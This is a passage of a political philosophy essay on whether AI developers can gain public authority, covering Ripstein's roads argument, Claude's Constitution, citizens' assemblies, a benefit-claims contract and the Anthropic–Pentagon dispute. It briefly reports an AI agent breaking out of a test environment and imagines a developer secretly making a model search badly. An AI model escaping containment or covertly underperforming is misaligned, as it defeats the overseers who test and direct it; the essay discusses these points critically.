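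Ripstein gives such an account in *Force and Freedom*, in a chapter about roads. Suppose you own a house and other people own all the land around it. Each neighbor may refuse to let you cross, since that is part of owning land. If they all refuse, you cannot leave your house, and nobody can visit you. Even if they let you through, you still need some owner's permission to go anywhere, and the people whose land lies between you and a friend decide whether you can meet, trade or make an agreement.

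Your neighbors do not wrong you by refusing to let you cross their land, and no one has changed your entitlements, since you never had a right to cross. Ripstein concludes that the fault lies in a system of property that has no public roads. The state must provide a network of public rights of way that connects every piece of private land to every other, "on terms consistent with the freedom of its citizens". A landowner who offered a wide, free path would not solve the problem, because you would still need his permission. Several competing paths would not solve it either, just as ten benefactors would not free the person in Cordelli's example who lives on charity.

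This is the best Kantian reply to Lazar's objection. It accepts that private decisions can together leave people dependent in a way that matters to justice, even when each one is rightful. It also keeps the test, because a neighbor who refuses you is still exercising a private right, though the law that lets his refusal matter so much has to change.

Ebels-Duggan also objects that the roads argument shifts from what people are entitled to do, which is how Ripstein officially understands freedom, to what they are *able* to do, since someone surrounded by private land can't go anywhere. A defender can answer that being trapped by a mountain range would only be bad luck, whereas the law forbids you to cross your neighbors' land, and the law is supposed to be made in your name too. This seems right, but it doesn't fully explain why the state owes people a road and not, say, the bus fare to travel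 along it. A similar difficulty arises with AI, where almost anything might count as something people need.

### When access to AI is like a road

Roads matter in Ripstein's argument because people need them to deal with one another at all, and usefulness alone would not be enough. A student who would write better essays with the latest model does not need it in this sense. Neither does an accountant whose rivals have a better model, though both are at a disadvantage, like the shopkeeper.

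The comparison gets closer when people deal with one another through a model. Suppose most companies leave their buying to AI agents, and these agents deal only with other agents from the same two developers. A furniture maker without an account could own her workshop and have the best chairs in the country, yet be unable to sell them to willing customers. The two developers would decide who may trade with whom, much as the landowners did. The plumber is an intermediate case. People can still telephone her if they hear of her some other way, but this helps her less the more they rely on the model.

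It also matters whether people can use a model without depending on its developer's permission. If the developer has published the model for download, anyone with suitable computers can run it without asking each time. This resembles having a second road only if people can get the computers. If they have to rent them from a handful of firms, they need those firms' permission instead.

For most users in 2026, access to a particular model is probably still more like access to a good shop than access to a road. This is an empirical judgment, and it could soon be wrong in some trades.

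### What the comparison would justify

If access to a model did become as necessary as access to a road, that would not give its developer public authority. When everyone has to cross a landowner's field, he does not gain the powers of a town council, and their need to cross is a reason to limit his control over the field. The state could likewise limit a developer's control by regulation, by imposing a duty to serve, or by providing access itself.

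Regulation of AI developers is the easiest to justify on Kantian grounds. Kant thought that the state may inspect any association that could affect public well-being (6:325), and that it may dissolve corporations as long as it compensates the living people who lose by this (6:324). He returned to the topic after Kypke, a professor at his university, left money for student housing on very restrictive terms, which Kant and the other members of the university senate had to carry out. In pages added to the second edition of the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant insisted that no founder can bind later generations forever. By the same reasoning, a developer could not resist reform by pointing to its founding mission, however noble. Kant did not want officials to run everything, and he quoted with approval a merchant who asked the government first to "build good roads" but wanted it to leave trade alone.

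Price controls or safety rules alone would still leave people needing the developer's permission, so the developer of a road-like service should also have a duty to serve. The common law long required innkeepers and carriers to accept any traveler who could pay, unless they had a good reason to refuse. A developer with the same duty could still ban people who used its model for fraud, but a public body would decide which reasons were good enough, and banned users could appeal to it. The duty would not require giving everyone access to every ability. Just as a public road can be closed to tanks, the strongest cyber abilities could stay restricted, provided that public rules determined who got them.

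Even a duty to serve everyone does not require a business to stay open, so an innkeeper who must accept all guests may still close the inn. If people could no longer deal with one another without a certain kind of model, its developer could leave them unable to do so by withdrawing it, and rules about fair treatment of customers would not help. The state would then need a way to keep a model running, by building one, buying one, or taking one over and compensating the owner.

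## Whether a responsible developer could earn authority of its own

A government that took over a model might run it worse than the developer had. A developer might test its models more carefully than any regulator would, know far more about them, and treat people more fairly than many of their own governments do. It might have twice held back a model that everyone later agreed would have helped someone start an epidemic. If this developer announced safety rules for the whole industry, would anyone have to obey them?

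### The case for obeying

Buchanan's and Waldron's accounts of natural duty supply most of an argument that a company could have such authority, though neither of them makes that argument. Protection against dangerous models requires common rules, because one careless developer can cause the harm that all the others take care to avoid. If governments are too slow or too ignorant to set those rules, and one company is clearly able to, then on Waldron's view the fact that it stands out may be reason enough to accept its authority. Buchanan would insist on a democratic vote wherever one is possible, but there is no elected body that could hold one for the whole world.

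The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers a reason to treat the company's rules as binding and not just as good advice. On his account, one person has authority over another if the second person would better follow the reasons that already apply to him by obeying the first person's directives than by relying on his own judgment. Engineers at a rival lab who reconsidered each of the company's rules would sometimes talk themselves out of a rule that was right. If they know this, they should stop reconsidering and comply.

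### Obstruction, advice and obedience

This argument might establish that other people should not obstruct the company, that they have good reason to follow its advice, or that its decisions bind them. Only a binding decision would still have to be followed if the company were mistaken. If the man with the key to the reservoir shuts the valve because the water is poisoned, a neighbor who forces it open does wrong, but only because of the poison. If the water turns out to be clean, the neighbor may open the valve. Similarly, a patient who learns that her doctor misread the scan no longer has a reason to take the pills. But a man who loses a boundary dispute in court has to move his fence even if the judge got the boundary wrong.

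Suppose the company's rules require every developer to run a particular test before releasing a model with advanced biological skills. A rival that releases a dangerous model without any test wrongs the people it endangers, whether or not the company has made a rule. But suppose the rival runs a different test that is about as good. If the company has authority, the rival has still done wrong by breaking the rule. Kantians deny that the rival has done wrong, because the choice of test is only the company's own.

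Kantians can accept that others should not sabotage a responsible developer's safety work and would be foolish to ignore its advice. They deny only that its decisions are binding on others. The duty not to obstruct the developer's work still allows a legislature to regulate it and a court to hear a case against it.

Kantians can accept much of Raz's argument. A sailor who always does better by following an old pilot's directions should probably follow them without arguing. If he ignores them, he is reckless and may wrong his passengers, but he doesn't wrong the pilot, and the pilot has no right to fine him.

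Emergencies are a harder case. Suppose the company learns that a rival is hours away from releasing something catastrophic. It cannot get any official to act, so it breaks into the rival's computers to stop the release. A Kantian can allow this, much as the law often allows people to use force to defend a stranger. But the defender has to answer afterwards to a court, which decides whether the danger was real. A company that claimed authority would be claiming that its own judgment settled that question.

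Sometimes any common rule is better than none, and everyone already follows the company's. Departing from it could then be dangerous in itself, like driving on the left in a country where people drive on the right. But the resulting duty to follow the company's rule depends on what people are actually doing. If they all switched to another safe rule, the duty would be to follow that one instead, and the company would have no grounds for complaint.

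A drawback of the Kantian view is that it may allow harm that obedience to the company would have prevented. Where competent people disagree about what is safe, nobody has to accept the company's answer, even if it is usually right. Kantians must say that the remedy is to create a public body that can settle the matter. The company would have an especially strong duty to help because it knows the most.

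### Consent from a billion users

A company might accept all this and try to become a public authority by its own efforts. The simplest way would be to cite how many users it has. ChatGPT had over a billion monthly users by June 2026, according to the political theorist Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. Only India and China have populations that large.

The users' agreement cannot bind anyone else, because no private association can bind strangers. It also gives the company only contractual rights over the users themselves. *The Code Is Not the Law* (Klaassen and Schroeder, 2026) describes how businesses that build on Anthropic's model Claude accept the company's usage policies, while their customers accept the businesses' own terms. Such terms can change on notice. In August 2025, Anthropic changed its consumer policy so that it could train models on existing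 users' conversations unless they opted out, and extended the time it could keep data from 30 days to five years. A user who stayed made a contract about her data but didn't authorize anyone to govern in her name.

Even if every adult on Earth accepted the company's terms, it would have only several billion separate agreements, each of which the user could end by leaving, and people born afterward would not have agreed to anything.

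### Charters and trusts

Some developers write a public purpose into their legal form. In Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. If the directors fail to do this, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue them, which excludes the people who are supposed to benefit.

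An independent trust goes further. Anthropic, for example, set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and help to choose its directors. This partly answers Cordelli's complaint about WorkOpts, because trustees who own no shares have less reason to care about an 8 percent return. It does not answer Ripstein's objection, because although the trustees may be wiser and less selfish than the shareholders, they get their power from the company's own documents, and the public does not instruct them and cannot remove them.

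Facebook designed its Oversight Board to resemble a supreme court that reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. In *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that the board's authority comes from Facebook's priorities and not from any self-governing community. The board can overrule the company, but it does so by applying the company's rulebook.

### A published constitution

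In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behavior it wants Claude to have and which it uses in training. The document's case for the company's oversight of Claude starts from the possibility that training has gone wrong. Current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without being aware of it, so humans must keep enough control to limit the damage and correct the errors. Anthropic therefore asks Claude to support the company's ability to do this "in the current critical period of AI development."

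When Anthropic, its business customers and its users disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes "get the final say," though it acknowledges that it must comply with government regulation. Claude would not have to cooperate with an employee who bypassed those processes. Anthropic also wants Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic itself, seize power illegitimately, and it warns that a model which always submitted to its developer would be only as good as that developer.

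This is a claim to authority over a model, which is much more modest than a claim to authority over people. A company that makes a machine it doesn't fully trust should be able to switch it off. Because models may be flawed, some human should be able to correct Claude, and for now the developer is the obvious candidate. This argument would not justify Anthropic deciding anything for people who have no dealings with it, and Anthropic does not use it that way.

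Anthropic also gives Claude questions to ask when judging whether someone's power is legitimate: did the person gain it by a fair process, is it subject to real checks, and do they use it openly? Its examples of fair processes include building better products, forming voluntary alliances and winning elections. This is sensible guidance for spotting a coup. A Kantian would add that better products and alliances can win customers and allies, but of these three processes only an election could help to give anyone a right to make law.

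Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, praises the seriousness of Anthropic's constitution but denies that publishing it made it legitimate, because readers can see what Anthropic intends but cannot hold it to account. He is especially troubled that Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and has confirmed that models it supplies to the US military would not necessarily be trained on it. When the Department of Defense demanded unrestricted use of Claude in February 2026, Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. It relied on its contract, and the constitution played no part. Abiri credits the company for resisting but thinks that legislatures and treaties, rather than one chief executive's courage, should determine whether AI may pick bombing targets.

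Klaassen and Schroeder add that a state's constitution assigns different people to write, enforce and interpret the law. Anthropic does all three for its own document. It could divide these jobs among separate departments, which might improve its decisions, but every department would still work for Anthropic.

Abiri's argument is strongest where a model's values affect decisions about what people may do or what they are owed. He sometimes writes as if the constitution governed everyone Claude affects, but it usually doesn't if the test is whether a decision changes people's entitlements. A user who dislikes Claude's manners or ethical views is in much the same position as someone who dislikes a newspaper's editorial line.

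### Asking the public

Abiri thinks private constitutions have a "political community deficit" because no democratic body has had the authority to settle their principles. He proposes a "Public Constitutional AI" instead. Citizens would help draft a constitution, and the law would require developers to train every frontier model in the jurisdiction on it. He leaves the details open, and suggests that public bodies might also interpret the constitution's principles case by case.

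If a legislature enacted such a scheme, it would bind developers because the legislature had made it law. A Kantian could accept this for rules about weapons or fraud but might hesitate to let the law prescribe a complete set of values for every model. Citizens would not become more independent if the state wrote every newspaper's editorial policy, no matter how many of them had helped to draft it.

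Anthropic tried a voluntary version in 2023. With the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that experiments with public participation, it asked roughly 1,000 Americans, representative by age, gender, income and geography, for principles an AI model should follow. Abiri reports that the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's by about half and put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. When researchers trained a model on each, the one trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well at language and reasoning. Abiri complains that Anthropic's 2026 constitution uses none of this.

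The experiment is good evidence that public input can improve a model. That would justify asking the public again, but improving a model isn't the same as having authority. Anthropic chose the question, the participants and what to do with the answers. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, find this pattern in much company-run participation. Firms usually consult people about narrow features or particular policies, often too late to change the main design, and keep the right to decide which recommendations are feasible. They may also leave contentious questions off the agenda.

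Cohen and Suzor want outsiders to be able to challenge a developer's decisions without being invited to. This requires that people can organize, get information that doesn't come from the company, and rely on some separation of powers. Directors could arrange part of this, but some of it would take legislation. A developer that did its part would be easier to correct, and its decisions would probably be better. But as long as it could reject every challenge it heard, the decisions would still be its own.

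### Who may convene everybody?

Erman and Furendal, in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, argue that technology companies have the wrong kind of authority for making AI governance democratic. The companies have epistemic authority, because people trust their knowledge, and market authority, because of their economic power. But a "democratic agent," in their sense, decides on laws or policies on behalf of others, and must be authorized by those people or by a body they have authorized. The companies have no such authorization, and even a company that faithfully passed on citizens' concerns would not qualify without it.

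Erman and Furendal contrast AI companies with the International Committee of the Red Cross, which monitors compliance with the laws of war under a mandate from the Geneva Conventions. States usually delegate such tasks to organizations with what Erman and Furendal call moral authority, which comes from a mission that people widely approve of. They think companies with market power are unlikely to receive a similar mandate. Companies could still be "agents of democracy," which strengthen values such as transparency and accountability, provided their commitment is more than public relations.

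Landemore comes close to the opposite view. She argues that the heads of AI companies may be best placed to organize a global deliberation about AI, since no government has ever been in contact with so many people at once. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week. Meta had already held online discussions among nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries about harassment in virtual reality.

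Landemore proposes starting with a consultation run through AI models, which could produce a draft global constitution within months. People would then discuss and correct the draft in live online groups with AI facilitators. Local and national citizens' assemblies would follow if time allowed, and a global assembly could then ratify, amend or replace the text. She wants the United Nations to convene that assembly and to make sure the companies do not end up owning the process.

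These positions conflict less than they seem to, because convening a meeting, which anyone may do, is different from ruling on its outcome. Landemore concedes that the early draft would have limited legitimacy, and the finished constitution would not be binding as a treaty is. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face some consequences for ignoring.

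Convening still gives a company influence. Landemore cites an investigation in which *The Economist* compared 25 leading models with survey answers from 88 countries. The models often expressed more extreme values than the average respondent and understated the world's moral diversity. If the same models summarized what humanity wanted, their developers' choices could shape the draft without anyone intending it.

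Landemore answers worries about exclusion by pointing out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected these constitutions instead of declaring them void. This is a serious challenge to Kantians, because if public authority has often grown from such beginnings, a company's draft might gain it too. But if anything made those constitutions binding on later generations, it was the courts, legislatures and elections through which people kept applying and changing them, not the drafters' initiative. A company's draft would need similar institutions before it could bind anyone, and the company cannot supply them by itself.

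### Limits that developers agree among themselves

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers adopt common limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that, under the proposal, the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

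Their main argument is about assurance. A careful developer has less reason to hold back if its rivals will overtake it. In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after an AI agent had broken out of a test environment. It says the pause put it at a real disadvantage. On the day of the proposal, Dario Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development. He said Anthropic was delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and would in future wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

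Each company may restrain itself like this without anyone's permission. A contract among them would give each signatory some assurance about the others, which could make the world a good deal safer, but it couldn't impose a duty on a company that hadn't signed. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a short commentary that shares the proposal's title, *People must remain in control of the future*, concludes that the proposal amounts to having no limits. That is a little harsh, since a limit still applies until it is raised, but his conclusion is hard to disprove until somebody specifies a limit.

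The signatories might also pressure outsiders, for instance by persuading chipmakers not to supply them. A chipmaker may normally choose its customers. But if all the important suppliers joined in, a newcomer would need the group's permission to enter the industry, much as the homeowner in Ripstein's example needs the surrounding landowners' permission to leave his house. The group would then control its competitors without having gained any right to regulate them.

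Altman and Brockman themselves say that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. On a Kantian view, the limits they set are best understood as a draft that legislatures could adopt, change or reject.

### If the firm could not take it back

Many critics object that a company can abandon any of these arrangements. Abiri says that voluntary principles last until they become inconvenient. His example is OpenAI. In 2024 its chief executive described advertising as a last resort, and in January 2026 the company announced personalized ads. Klaassen and Schroeder cite Anthropic's overhaul of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had committed to stop developing certain dangerous models even if it fell behind its rivals. It presented this commitment as binding, then walked it back.

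These reversals are good reasons not to rely on promises, but they don't explain why the promises fail to create public authority. Parliaments often repeal their own laws, and those laws still bind people until then. The relevant difference is who may make the change, since citizens can replace a parliament that repeals a good law but have no comparable way to replace a company's board.

Suppose, then, that a company did bind itself forever. To some extent this may happen by accident. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic does not specify who must approve changes to the constitution. He also argues that the company can't quietly drop it, because discussion of it will spread through the data that developers use to train future models. A company could go further and put its values into a charter that nobody had the power to amend.

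A permanent private rule would stop the company from changing its mind, but it would also stop everyone else from correcting the company's mistakes. People would be subject to a choice the company's founders had made once and for all, which is what Kant objected to in perpetual foundations. Such a rule is just as private as a revocable one, though it may be more predictable and easier to plan around.

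A better plan would be for a company to give permanent control of its model to a citizens' assembly. Anthropic, for example, could transfer Claude to an assembly chosen by lot from the whole world, and keep no power to overrule it or take the model back. The assembly could decide how to train Claude and when to switch it off. This would remove the objection that the company always has the last word, and the assembly's decisions might well be fairer than any board's.

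But Anthropic could give the assembly only the powers Anthropic itself had. It never had a right to tell Google what to build or a hospital what risks to accept, so the assembly would not have one either. To bind Google or the hospital, the assembly would need power from legislatures, which could grant it whether or not Anthropic gave the assembly anything.

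## When a developer acts as an agent of public institutions

A legislature that can give power to a citizens' assembly can also give power to a company. If a government hires a developer to do public work, do the developer's decisions count as the public's?

In a passage that Volokh quotes, Dorfman and Harel concede that a firm's employees would count as public officials if they took part in a shared practice that politicians could guide and change. In this case, which they call "fantastic", the firm would have to abandon the purposes it exists for, whether profit or some ideal, and defer to state officials in everything to do with the task.

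Volokh thinks a government can realistically exercise such control through what he calls regulation by contract. It can demand the power to intervene in a contractor's decisions, hold the contractor to the same standards of openness as a public agency, and reserve the right to end the contract at any time without paying damages, much as many employers can dismiss their employees. A firm that dislikes these terms need not bid, and one that accepts them for enough money is still pursuing its private purposes.

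He also doesn't think past failures settle the matter. Even if every private prison so far has been terrible, that may be because the governments that hired the companies didn't care. A bad record gives voters a good reason to oppose an actual proposal, but it doesn't show that private prisons have to be bad.

Volokh invents a company called Rent-a-Bureaucrat to show what a contract could achieve. It trains civil servants more cheaply than the existing schools and places them in government agencies. They remain the company's employees, but they wear the agency's uniform, learn its ways, obey its managers and have the same job protection as everyone else there. The company never interferes. It makes its profit from the part of their salaries that would otherwise have gone to repay student loans. Volokh thinks these employees would satisfy Cordelli as well as Dorfman and Harel.

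He seems right about this case. Like Cordelli's clerk, a developer may take public work for the money, provided the money doesn't influence the decisions the developer makes for the public. Whether a contract can ensure this depends on the details.

### A contract to decide benefit claims

Suppose a housing department hires a developer to supply and run a model that decides 200,000 benefit claims a year. The statute gives the benefit to households below a certain income but doesn't define "household". Under a five-year contract, the department pays the developer for each claim it closes and fines it if claimants win appeals against more than 2 percent of its decisions. The developer's staff write the instructions the model follows in doubtful cases, and the developer keeps those instructions secret.

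One claimant has a brother who sleeps on her sofa three nights a week. If he belongs to her household, his wages count and she gets nothing. The developer's staff notice that such cases take a long time to investigate and that people who lose them rarely appeal. The staff instruct the model to treat anyone who regularly sleeps at the address as a member of the household. This is a reasonable reading of the statute, and a civil servant might have chosen it too.

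The contract does badly on Cordelli's four conditions. The staff act intentionally when they write the instruction, but it is doubtful that anyone validly authorized them to define a household. The legislature let the department hire help with claims, and nobody seems to have noticed that the help would include making this rule. The staff also chose the rule because it closes claims quickly, which is not a reason they may act on in their public role. Their reading may fall within the job as the department understood it, but the department cannot see the instruction and so cannot review it.

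The contract fails both of Dorfman and Harel's conditions. The staff share the habits of the developer's other employees rather than those of the department's officials. A minister who disliked the rule about brothers could not change it for five years without breaking the contract.

American law has a partial remedy for this problem. Private prisons must respect the same constitutional rights as public ones because courts treat imprisonment as a traditional and exclusive function of government. Volokh notes, however, that federal inmates generally have to sue the company for damages under state law. A similar rule for benefits might entitle the woman to a fair hearing. That would protect her from some bad decisions, but she would still be subject to the company's definition of a household.

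### Redrafting the contract

In a second draft, the department pays a fixed monthly fee that doesn't depend on how many claims the developer closes or how it decides them. The department writes and publishes the instructions, and the minister can change them at any time. When a claim raises a question that the instructions don't settle, the model passes it to a civil servant. The department can end the contract whenever it likes without paying damages.

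This is much better, but the developer still makes important choices. Its engineers have to turn the department's instructions into something the model reliably follows, and they decide how uncertain the model must be before it refers a claim to a civil servant. If the engineers set that threshold too high, civil servants will never see most of the doubtful cases.

The developer also trained the model long before the department hired the company, and gave the model values that the department did not choose. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reports an experiment with four leading language models on versions of the trolley problem, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save five. All four were more willing than human participants to divert a runaway trolley. When saving the five meant pushing someone off a bridge or letting an otherwise saveable patient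 die, Anthropic's Claude was very hesitant, while the other three models usually chose to sacrifice the one. Housing departments don't face such choices, but a model's view of who deserves the benefit of the doubt could affect claims in an equally hidden way.

A third draft borrows from Rent-a-Bureaucrat. The engineers who adapt the model work inside the department under civil service rules, and the developer cannot promote, punish or reward them. The department holds its own copy of the model, which the developer cannot alter. The engineers test this copy on old doubtful cases and ask the department to approve the threshold for passing on claims. Civil servants continue to decide a random tenth of all claims, to stay in practice and to compare their decisions with the model's. Claimants can appeal to a public tribunal.

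This version probably passes, unless a machine's decision has some flaw that no contract can fix. The department has clear authority over how a household is defined and keeps the ability to do the work itself, so it has hardly given up self-rule. The engineers may care only about their pay, but they have no private reason to favor one reading of the statute over another. They share the department's practice, which the minister can change.

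The contract passes because the developer has given up almost all its discretion. The engineers have become officials in every respect except who employs them, and the developer sells software for a fee. Dorfman and Harel would call this public provision and Volokh would call it successful privatization, but the label matters less here than the discretion the developer had to give up.

A developer might refuse government work that came with strict public rules. Cordelli argues that governments privatize to save money and gain flexibility, that strict public rules defeat this purpose, and that many private organizations would be irrational to accept work under such rules. Volokh replies that governments have many reasons to privatize, and that they can find out what firms will accept by inviting bids and comparing them with the cost of doing the work in-house. Cordelli also worries that the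 state would take over civil society if it made private organizations behave like public offices. Volokh answers that hiring the same people as civil servants would restrict them just as much.

Volokh's reply is less reassuring when only a few companies can supply what the government wants. A leading developer might refuse to let the department hold a copy of its most valuable model. The department could then choose a weaker model it can control, which may be good enough to apply a rule about households. In *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI*, Ramos similarly recommends that countries that cannot build their own leading models invest in smaller open-source models suited to local needs and values.

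### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US military began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic later loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on February 26, according to a later court opinion described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

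On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the same day that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a legal summary. On March 3 he formally determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems posed a supply-chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

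Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had acted under two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on August 27. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim" and notes that the ban on contractors covered even business unrelated to the military. Lin held that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, and wrote that an empty appeal to national security was no "blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports. She also noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic, which did not suggest a genuine fear of sabotage.

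MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports the government's argument that this ruling did not affect the other designation, a separate action under a different law. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk. Krumins and Ligon (2026) explain in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* that the majority reasoned that balancing the risks of new technology was part of Hegseth's job.

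Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings that had favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Declining a job and directing it

Anthropic's two limits were mainly a refusal to supply a service, which is a matter of private right. The company did not claim that the United States had a duty to do without autonomous weapons, or that a rival would wrong anyone by helping to build them. The Pentagon could look for another supplier. Even Thayer (2026), who criticizes Lin's decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may decline the government's business. He objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a technology the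 military depends on.

His objection is strong against some kinds of control. It isn't obvious when surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance. If an analyst used Claude to search the phone records of 10,000 people who were near a bombing, and the developer's staff decided that afternoon that 10,000 was too many, they would be directing a public investigation that their company had agreed to assist. It would be worse if they secretly made the model search badly. Dorfman and Harel argue that private parties cannot carry out the state's decisions for it in war. An army may buy a company's software but may not let the company choose the targets.

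A developer that works for the state should settle the limits on what it will do before it signs a contract, in terms clear enough for the government to plan around. If the two sides later disagree about what a limit means, the developer can go to court or give notice and leave. It may refuse an unlawful order, as a civil servant should. But while it does the job, public officials have to decide doubtful cases, because otherwise the company is making policy within a public task.

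### What the state may not demand

The same arguments also limit what the government may do. Ripstein argues that officials have only the powers the law gives them, and Cordelli argues that they may use those powers only for public purposes. A government that wants a company's help therefore cannot simply order the company to provide it, however useful the help would be.

The government can easily justify declining to buy Claude because nobody has a right to government business. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at a hearing in May, a lawyer for Anthropic said the government could just not buy a model that didn't meet its needs. Hegseth's announcement about contractors went much further. Under it, a caterer who fed soldiers and used Claude to do her accounts would have had to give up either the military work or Claude.

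If Hegseth wanted to punish a critic, he resembled Cordelli's lawmakers, who passed the law their voters wanted but did so for their donors. He may have had the power to act, but he would have used it for a reason his office excludes. Lin's ruling fits this analysis. The appeals court reviewed a different decision and largely trusted the Pentagon's judgment about risk. Kantians need not object to such deference in principle, since some public official has to make these judgments and will sometimes be wrong.

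But they should worry about how far the trust extends. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. If Anthropic is right, contractors keep their government work only as long as he chooses, and nobody can easily tell whether he is exercising his office or his own will.

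A legislature might still compel a developer to serve in a grave emergency, much as states have requisitioned ships in wartime. A Kantian could accept this if a general law defined the emergency, limited the service to a public purpose and compensated the owner. The developer would then have a duty to obey the law, which is different from a duty to accept whatever contract a minister proposes.

### Being regulated and being an agent

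Most plans for governing AI would regulate developers without making them agents of public institutions. A licensed developer acts for itself within limits the public has set, just as a restaurant that passes a health inspection may still choose its menu for profit and is responsible for its own food. An agent decides for the public, so it may not let profit influence its decisions, and citizens share responsibility for what it does.

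*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes two proposals in the US Congress that would regulate developers quite strictly. Neither was law when the article appeared on December 4, 2026. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The approval would be a public act, but the release would remain the developer's own. This distinction depends on the regulator making a real judgment. If officials only checked that the developer had completed its own safety report, the developer would be close to licensing itself.

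The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would still be officials, and their presence would not make the companies' engineers officials. But if, as in Dorfman and Harel's account, officials learn what the public interest requires by working alongside one another, evaluators who spend years among a developer's engineers may start to see the job as the engineers do. The regulator could reduce this risk by rotating evaluators and bringing them back regularly to work with their colleagues.

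Governments can also influence developers by buying from them. Public purchasing accounts for about 13 percent of GDP in the rich countries of the OECD, and Ramos notes that contracts can require safety tests, transparency about algorithms and ways to challenge harmful decisions. These terms may make a supplier behave better without making it an agent. A company that sells a tax office a well-tested translation tool needs to meet the conditions for an agent only if, like the housing developer, it also gets to decide what people owe or are entitled to.

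Private certifiers are harder to classify. Kariv-Teitelbaum (2021), in *Privatization of Regulation*, observes that private auditors already monitor schools and that a private organization sets the standards of treatment in many hospitals. A company that tested AI models and published its opinion would only be giving advice, as a mechanic does about brakes. But if the law banned the sale of uncertified models, the certifier would decide what developers may do, and it would need to act for the public. It would have trouble doing so if developers chose and paid it, since a strict certifier would lose customers to a lenient one.

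Defenders of private certification would point to the certifiers' expertise. Engel explains that German constitutional law normally reserves sovereign powers for officials whose appointment can be traced back to parliament. It may let private bodies exercise these powers, but only with an explicit justification, such as superior expertise. Expertise is a good reason to let a private laboratory test a model and report what it finds, but a weaker reason to let it decide how much risk everyone else should accept, because a public body can decide that after reading the report.

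Public ownership would let a government keep a model running when a private owner might withdraw it, but would not by itself make the developer's decisions public. As Volokh points out, Dorfman and Harel define "public" by how an organization works, so replacing a well-designed private company with a corrupt state agency could count as privatization. A state-owned developer that had to earn a commercial return and ignored elected politicians would have much the same problems as WorkOpts.

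### Directing people who know more

Each of these arrangements requires officials who understand what developers are doing. Governments can lose that expertise when they outsource work, and Cordelli adds that outsourcing makes them easier to pressure, because companies can threaten to take their resources to another country.

The Pentagon dispute is mixed evidence on whether a government that relies on a private developer remains in charge. After calling Anthropic a risk to national security, Hegseth still expected it to provide services for up to six months while the military switched to a replacement. That reliance casts doubt on the government's claim to be in charge. But the Pentagon could order the switch, and a government that can replace a supplier is not under that supplier's control.

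Officials don't need to know as much as the people they direct. A health minister can run a hospital service without being able to perform surgery, but she relies on doctors in the service to tell her when a surgeon is doing badly. Similarly, a government that hires a developer needs some experts of its own and a way to manage without a developer that ignores instructions. The housing department has both, since its civil servants still decide claims and it holds a copy of the model.

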